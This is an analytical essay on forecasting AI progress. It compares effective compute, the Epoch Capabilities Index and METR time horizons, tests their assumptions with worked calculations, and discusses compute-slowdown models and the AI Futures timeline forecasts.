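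*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a 2025 article by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, considers what happens once AI systems take over AI research. It puts the recent growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and uses that rate to convert 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of possible efficiency gains into 6 to 16 years of progress. The discussion under the article turned to a new paradigm that might bring massive progress without much growth in effective compute. One reader found this confusing, because a gain in capability is by definition a gain in effective compute. On this reader's view, the size of the gain is how much more compute the old paradigm would have needed to match it, even if that amount is infinite.

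The reply was that the size of the gain depends on the paradigm used to measure it. If doubling the compute for a new kind of AI added as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today, an advance worth ten orders of magnitude on today's curve would be worth only 3.3 doublings, or a factor of ten, on the new one. This makes sense of the original phrase, but it also makes a growth figure for effective compute meaningless until the forecaster says which paradigm's curve it refers to.

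### The jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5

In the AI Futures model, for example, effective compute increases 10,000-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It is hard to say what evidence could have shown this figure to be wrong, even though it is a specific number about two well-known models.

GPT-5's time horizon could not have changed the figure of 10,000, because the modellers took the trend in time horizons by release date and replaced each date with the effective compute their model assigns to it. A longer or shorter horizon would instead have changed how much effective compute an hour-long task seems to need.

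Physical compute slightly constrains estimates of how much effective compute grew. On rough outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-5 about 10^26. For effective compute to have grown 10,000-fold, better methods would have to supply the remaining factor of 1,000 in 29 months, or about 17-fold a year. Anson Ho's guess for improvements across all of training was tenfold a year, with a range of 2- to 50-fold. Combined with the tenfold growth in physical compute, that range implies that effective compute grew between about 50-fold and 130,000-fold over the 29 months.

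A more independent check uses the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built in 2025 from benchmark scores alone, with no information about compute or dates. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65. In Meta's Llama families, where the recipe stayed the same, capability rose by an average of 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. The jump is therefore worth

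e^((2.65 − 1.60) / 0.168) ≈ 520-fold

The increase in effective compute is 190-fold when calculated with the slope of the Llama 2 family and about 6,300-fold with the slope of Llama 3.1. It would be 10,000-fold with a slope of 0.114, which is slightly below the lower of these two slopes.

Cunningham and colleagues find a steeper slope, with the Epoch Capabilities Index rising about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase should add 60 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced about 15 points a year since 2024, or only 36 points over 29 months. But the 6.5-point slope comes from comparing models whose methods improved as their compute grew, so it probably includes some of the effect of better methods. The 10,000-fold figure looks high on this evidence, though nobody has measured the slope for GPT-5's own recipe.

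There is a cheaper and more direct test. The AI Futures model defines effective compute by how much compute the present-day training process would need to match each earlier model. If GPT-5's process is the present-day one, it should match GPT-4 with a ten-thousandth of GPT-5's compute, or about 10^22 FLOP, which is far less than GPT-3 took in 2020. OpenAI could easily train such a model, though the test requires that it use no stronger model as a teacher. If matching GPT-4 took 10^24 FLOP instead, the true increase in effective compute would be a hundredfold. The reverse test, using GPT-4's methods and 10,000 times its compute, would take 10^29 FLOP, about 200 times the largest published estimate for any training run.

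### The comparison with productivity

Economists have long worked with a quantity of the same kind. Total factor productivity is the part of economic growth that growth in capital and labour doesn't account for, also known as the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow. Suppose that output and capital each grow by 3 per cent a year, labour grows by 1 per cent, and capital receives a third of all income. Then

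residual = 3 − (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 1) ≈ 1.3 per cent

As Cunningham and colleagues point out, researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in the same way. Ho's team found that capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 a year on their scale. If physical compute grew 4.5-fold a year, then

growth of effective compute = e^(0.55 / 0.168) ≈ 26-fold a year
growth of the multiplier = 26 / 4.5 ≈ 5.9-fold a year

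The comparison with productivity is a fair defence against the charge that a residual is meaningless. Economists take the weights for capital and labour from data on wages and profits, not from the growth they want to explain. Forecasters can do something similar by training one recipe at several sizes to find the slope. With the slope fixed, the residual could still be onefold, which would mean no progress in methods, so a result of 5.9-fold is a real finding. The multiplier is also more robust than productivity in one way, because it depends only on which baseline run reaches the same capability level and so doesn't change when the capability scale is stretched or squeezed.

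But a residual contains everything the analyst failed to measure. If uncounted reinforcement learning meant that physical compute really grew ninefold a year, the multiplier's growth in the example would fall to 2.9-fold, although nobody's methods had changed. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) studies people doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks with AI assistance. It finds a total effect of 0.083 on the logarithm of the time a task takes, subtracts 0.048 for training compute, and attributes the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress. (These figures put compute's share at 58 per cent, though the study gives 56.) The remainder includes the users' own learning, such as how to write better prompts, so a forecaster who used it to project training efficiency would be counting that learning as an improvement in training methods.

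Effective compute also requires a stronger assumption than the comparison suggests. It places the residual M next to compute inside f, so doubling M must have exactly the same effect as doubling FLOP. Cunningham and colleagues rely on this assumption in their own calculation, but call its simplest version misspecified because past gains favoured large training runs. It also isn't clear that the residual belongs next to compute rather than data. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that better methods made compute go further at a continuous rate of 101 per cent a year (interval 25 to 215) and data at 38 per cent (interval −47 to 134). For language models, Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho's 2024 study for the opposite view, that most progress makes data go further. The two possibilities lead to different forecasts if developers run short of one input but not the other.

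Epoch AI concedes much of this in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation would affect the economy. It acknowledges that effective compute leaves out the difference between serial and parallel computation, the effect of scale, and the difference between achieving old capabilities with less compute and reaching new ones. Epoch AI still considers it useful enough, because algorithms have clearly improved AI and major laboratories use effective compute in their planning. That is some evidence that effective compute works from one training run to the next, where scale and methods change little, but weaker evidence for a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

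### Definition, trend and cause

People who say that effective compute drives capability may be offering a definition, describing a trend or making a causal claim. The definition only tells a forecaster how to convert better methods into an equivalent amount of compute, so it can be unhelpful but not false. The trend claim is that a multiplier measured on some models, tests and scales also holds for others. Results from existing models can contradict this. The causal claim is that if a developer changed only the compute or only the methods, capability would change by the amount that C × M implies, and establishing this requires an experiment.

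Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) make a similar distinction in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* They consider the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute falsifiable, because the curve could flatten, but not the claim that new abilities emerge unpredictably as loss falls, because nobody says in advance which abilities will appear or when. The power law is testable because it has no free multiplier, so it would be wrong if a run with ten times the compute brought no lower loss. A forecaster who is free to choose M, the multiplier for the quality of methods, could explain the same result by lowering M tenfold. To make effective compute testable too, the forecaster has to fix M using one set of results and then apply it unchanged to another.

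| Where the multiplier comes from | What it has to predict | Result that would count against effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Early models | Later models | Scores drift away from the projected curve |
| One benchmark | Another benchmark | Models with equal effective compute get unequal scores |
| Small training runs | Large training runs | The multiplier changes with compute |
| Separate innovations | All of them together | The joint gain differs from the product |

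### From early models to later ones

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test over time. It estimates the score a developer can expect to reach after post-training, given the FLOP spent on pre-training. It uses about 5,000 existing evaluations of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and about 2,400 new ones. For each of six benchmarks, it fits an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98 per cent of the models at every level of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, the curves are at 83 per cent for following instructions, 54 per cent for hard mathematics problems and 42 per cent for GPQA.

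The researchers divided the older models into four periods up to March 2025, fitted the curves on one period and tested them on the next. On four benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were mathematics, where later models kept exceeding the curve, and, to a lesser extent, instruction-following.

Using compute clearly improved the forecasts, but forecasts without it were still fairly close. Averaged over all the benchmarks and periods, the error in predicting that share was 2.2 percentage points with compute, against 3.6 points for a baseline that ignored compute and predicted one constant level for each benchmark. The gap was wider on the models used for fitting, where the errors were 1.8 and 4.1 points.

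The stable curves are good evidence for physical compute, but they fit poorly with the multiplier. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should match one from a year earlier trained with 3 × 10^24, and the best new models should score above the old curve. The expected gain from one quarter to the next is only 1.3-fold, which the test could easily miss. But Zhang and colleagues also evaluated models released up to March 2026, a year after the last period, and on most benchmarks the best results were still below the old curves. Only mathematics clearly showed the progress that a rising multiplier predicts, mostly among models with a lot of compute.

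This doesn't establish that methods stopped improving elsewhere. Many of the later models are new versions of old ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, is the base of between 113 and 197 models in each of the four periods, so the comparison largely tests progress in post-training rather than pre-training. The test also covered only the range of compute already observed, while a forecaster needs the curve to hold at levels of compute that nobody has used. Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, taken from models up to 2019, failed the same kind of test over a longer period because later methods improved much faster.

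### From one benchmark to another

If only C × M matters, two models with equal effective compute should get the same scores on every test, even if one has more FLOP and the other has better methods. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) starts from a similar hypothesis, that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.

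Ho's 2025 capability scale gives effective compute partial support. The team fitted 1,324 scores using about 250 numbers, one for each model and two for each benchmark, so the fit could easily have been poor. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81 per cent of the variation. The team then fitted a line from capability to time horizon on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest, where it explained 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. These results are weaker evidence than they look, because almost any two measures that rise as newer models appear will be correlated. Some of the errors also vary by company. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

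Zhang and colleagues found a larger difference between mathematics and knowledge. By the end of their data, the best attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters was about 94 per cent on the hard mathematics problems but only 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge. A small recent model can therefore match a much larger one on the first test but not on the second, so no single multiplier describes both comparisons. In their analysis, three underlying factors explained about 95 per cent of the variation across the six benchmarks, but only one rose steadily with compute.

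Growth rates agree better than individual scores do. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) calculated the multiplier's growth as a residual from time horizons and got about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's 2024 study found roughly threefold a year from text prediction, a very different measure that also leaves out post-training. But the newer estimate's interval is wide enough to include a rate ten times higher.

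### Across scales and combinations

A constant multiplier does not hold across scales. A forecaster who took the transformer's advantage over the LSTM from the smaller scale that Gundlach and colleagues tested would have underestimated it almost fourfold at the larger one. A multiplier that changes with scale in a stated way can do better, as Tian and colleagues' successful prediction for mixture of experts shows. But every extra parameter makes the formula easier to fit to existing data, so only predictions beyond the runs used to fit it count as evidence for it.

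So far, the gains measured for individual innovations have not multiplied when the innovations are combined, so Gundlach's team lowered its total for the smaller innovations to match the gain it had measured when using them together. Others can make the same adjustment if someone has tested that combination.

### What an experiment would have to change

Even a trend that passed all these tests could be misleading about causes. Companies try many recipes in small runs and give the largest budget to the best one, so the models with the most compute also tend to have the best methods. Success also attracts money for more chips. Both patterns make compute and capability rise together for reasons other than the effect of compute on capability, and data on published models alone can't separate those reasons from that effect.

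Developers already test part of the causal claim when they train models of several sizes with the same recipe. Only the scale of the run changes, so the fall in loss is an effect of compute. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin note that engineers rely on this regularity to choose designs before a large run. These experiments support including compute, C, in the equation, but they don't show that better methods can substitute for it.

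To test that, a laboratory could train a new method with 10^21 FLOP and find how much compute an old method needs to match its loss. If the old method needed 5 × 10^21 FLOP, M would be 5. The laboratory would then compare the two models on programming, mathematics and factual knowledge, none of which it had used to set M, and repeat the comparison with ten times the compute for each model. If the old method fell behind in the larger pair, M would depend on scale. If the models had equal loss but unequal programming scores, M would depend on the test. All four runs together would take about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, less than GPT-3's training used.

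Experiments on where better methods come from are harder. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), propose isolating how much of the progress comes from data and giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues would also like laboratories to vary the number of researchers at random, but recognise that this would be expensive. They suggest using AI agents in place of people, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both. The survey would be the cheapest option, but it would measure only managers' beliefs about what causes progress.

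Rushing and Gomez-Lavin recommend that machine-learning researchers register their hypotheses and analyses before running an experiment. For effective compute, a developer would publish the baseline, the value of M, the tests and a range of expected scores before training the model. If the model then scored outside that range, the prediction would have failed, and the developer could not rescue it by calculating a new M.

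## Forecasting from capability trends instead

A forecaster can avoid the compute multiplier by plotting a measure of capability against release dates and extending the line. The two best-known measures, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon, use no data on compute.

### How the two measures work

The ECI is a rescaled and regularly updated version of the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from benchmark scores in 2025. For a model with capability C, on a benchmark with difficulty D and slope s, the expected score is

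score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Epoch AI's researchers estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. Results from models scored on both an old test and a new one show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI says each model needs at least four scores from a pool of more than three dozen benchmarks. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, lists the benchmarks' subjects as coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) fixed at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

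Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Epoch AI got the higher rate by fitting a straight line to the scores of the 13 reasoning models that set a record up to June 2026. Extended to early September 2026, the line gives 165.3, with a 90 per cent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month. The prediction was close, although revisions to the index can move a model's score by about a point. For 1 January 2027, the line gives 170, with an interval of 166 to 176.

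METR's time horizon has a more concrete unit. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, that people have also done, and records how long the people took. It then fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

where t is the human time for a task, k is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h. The model itself may work much faster than people do.

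From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) released new estimates based on more tasks, and recent growth looked faster. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo now puts the doubling time at 4 months and Lifland at 4.5. In the first half of 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page updated as new models are tested, put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours.

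METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), includes a simple forecast. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and a month of work is about eight doublings longer. Models would reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release if the doubling time were 218 days, or 2.7 years after if it were four months. If the 39 minutes were wrong by a factor of two, the date would move by one doubling time.

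### What a trend needs and what it avoids

Forecasters can extend a capability trend without knowing how much compute a model was trained on, so the tenfold uncertainty about Astra's training compute does not affect the forecast. The trend also includes gains from data, post-training and longer reasoning, which forecasters do not need to separate.

The forecaster still needs to set a requirement, but in the trend's units instead of FLOP. The ECI trend line reaches about 184 at the start of 2028, but nobody knows whether a model that scores 184 could replace an engineer. A time horizon is easier to interpret, but people also disagree about which horizon would be enough.

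Capability trends can break, too. According to Epoch AI, the ECI began rising faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizon had a smaller acceleration, of 40 per cent, in October 2024. A forecaster who used only earlier data would have missed both changes. Extending the ECI trend for models without reasoning to September 2026 gives a score of about 145, which is 21 points below Astra's. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at the newer rate.

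### Where the tests stop working

METR cautioned in May 2026 that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the tasks it had. METR (2026) said in a February progress report that the tasks used to measure the original horizon had mostly taken people eight hours or less. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of 64 hours completes 89 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 128 hours completes 94 per cent. On 20 such tasks, the second model would complete one more on average, a difference that chance could easily hide.

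On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of when research will be automated depends on such abilities, so extrapolating the trend in coding may give too early a date.

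Errors in the human times are less of a problem. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at four months per doubling this is only about five months of progress. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this bias remains untested.

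A tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans also adds more difficulty for AI at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend that includes models whose horizons grew through the easier range can overstate how fast horizons will grow beyond it.

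Success on tests may not carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that models there manage much shorter tasks than METR's chart implies. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the chart would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard expected of an employee. Larsen's objection that the compute multiplier depends on the test therefore also applies to capability trends.

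### Estimating the effect of a compute slowdown

A trend plotted against dates has no inputs, so a forecaster cannot use it to work out what happens if chips or money run short. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use compute to forecast the effects of such a shortage. They assume that effective compute determines the time horizon, and that the multiplier grows as in Jones's model of innovation, with experiment compute as the only research input.

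The horizon and OpenAI's total research compute had both grown at steady exponential rates. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of that total, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

Here λ/β is the returns to research effort, as before, and γ measures how much the horizon lengthens when only training compute increases. The estimate of γ is 0.454, so ten times more compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer. Because everything multiplying the growth rate of compute is constant, halving that rate also halves the horizon's growth rate, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14.

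The researchers tested the relation on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which compute varies but the training method stays nearly the same. They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95 per cent after they corrected for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

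The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as the press reported them in 2025, and holds growth at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards. It assumes that hardware keeps getting cheaper as before. Under these assumptions, compute would grow at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Models would be able to do one-month tasks half the time in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the trend predicts, and 80 per cent of the time seven years later than the trend predicts.

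More distant milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins:

delay = (T − T₀) × (1/s − 1)

Here T is the milestone's date on the old trend, T₀ is the start of the slowdown, and s is the new growth rate as a fraction of the old one. If growth halves three years from now, a milestone due in four years arrives one year late, and one due in eight years arrives five years late. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns to compute, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Including human researchers made little difference, as halving compute growth then cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

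Later data change the dates. Going from a 16-hour horizon in spring 2026 to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months at four months each. Models would then reach the one-month milestone in mid-2027, before the assumed slowdown starts, so the slowdown would not delay it. It could still delay longer tasks and higher success rates. The acceleration since 2024 also weakens the claim that horizons had grown at a constant rate, which the researchers used to derive their equation.

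### Which assumptions the objections weaken

Scale dependence weakens this forecast less than it weakens most. If the multiplier rises as a power of compute, horizon growth is still proportional to compute growth, and only the shares attributed to compute and methods change. The objection about data affects the forecast more, because the model has no term for data. Developers could keep buying better data during a chip shortage, or run out of useful data while chips were plentiful. The value of γ is also uncertain because it comes from only two model families, and one of them, Llama 3.1, had an unexplained slope in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues.

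The weakest assumption is that better methods depend only on experiment compute. As the paper acknowledges, this rules out AI researchers accelerating progress without more chips. METR's November 2026 investigation of Anthropic provides direct evidence about this possibility. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

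The equation could still produce that result if experiment compute had accelerated instead. With λ/β at 0.95, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in an appendix, the growth rate of experiment compute would have had to nearly triple. Outsiders can't easily check the evidence because Anthropic redacted the most important parts, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports. The models behind the acceleration were also unreleased, so the public ECI record could not confirm it. If METR is right, the proportional rule understates how fast capability can grow when compute growth does not speed up. Slower compute growth could still cause delays, but the rule would no longer predict how long they last.

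### The AI Futures combination

The AI Futures model measures progress in effective compute. It predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The forecasters choose the time horizon such a system would have, then extrapolate the relation between time horizon and effective compute to estimate how much effective compute the system would need. They project effective compute separately, so slower growth in chips or staff delays the milestone.

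The forecast date depends on the horizon chosen. In the April update, Kokotajlo lowered the 80 per cent horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one. At four months per doubling, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say the method has "huge weaknesses". Perhaps no finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. People also disagree about whether each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. Going from 16 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, or 28 months at four months each. If each doubling instead takes 10 per cent less time than the last, models reach 2,000 hours in 21 months, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

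The group therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on coding uplift and the other on revenue. It prefers coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters track how quickly uplift minus 1 doubles. If uplift is 2 today, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 17, and the doubling time is six months, then uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 16, which takes four doublings, or two years.

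Uplift and revenue reflect real use, which tests may not, but both have problems. Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, while measured progress was only 1.9 times as fast as before. Reported productivity is therefore a poor guide to the overall pace of research. Revenue also depends on prices and how quickly customers adopt a product.

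Forecasters have revised their forecasts substantially in response to capability data. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in AI 2027, the group's 2025 scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that an AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

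### Which variable suits which purpose

| Purpose | Most suitable variable | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting a date | Time horizon or ECI for the next few years; effective compute as a check on later dates | Capability trends need no undisclosed inputs, but over longer periods the inputs may change |
| Studying a slowdown | Physical compute, split into training and experiments, and linked to a capability trend | The forecaster can change the input and calculate a delay |
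| Setting a regulatory threshold | Training compute to select models, then capability tests | Developers know the compute before training begins, while test results come later |
| Comparing laboratories | ECI for capability; the compute multiplier for efficiency | A company can lead by spending more or by using better methods |

How far ahead a capability trend is useful for forecasting dates depends on whether its tests can still distinguish the best models. A forecaster who extends the trend to 2040 also assumes that the combined input of chips, data and researchers behind it will keep growing. An effective-compute model at least makes part of that assumption explicit.

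Effective compute is least suited to setting a legal threshold, because the regulator would have to agree with each developer on a baseline, a test and a scale. A raw FLOP count requires no such agreement, but it would miss a model like GPT-5 that is more capable despite a smaller training run. Capability tests can catch such a model before release.

A single index can hide which laboratory is ahead at a particular kind of work. Astra led the overall ECI in September with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Lee also gives separate scores by subject. Astra's 170 in mathematics was a record, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164, which made it the more relevant model for forecasting automated coding.
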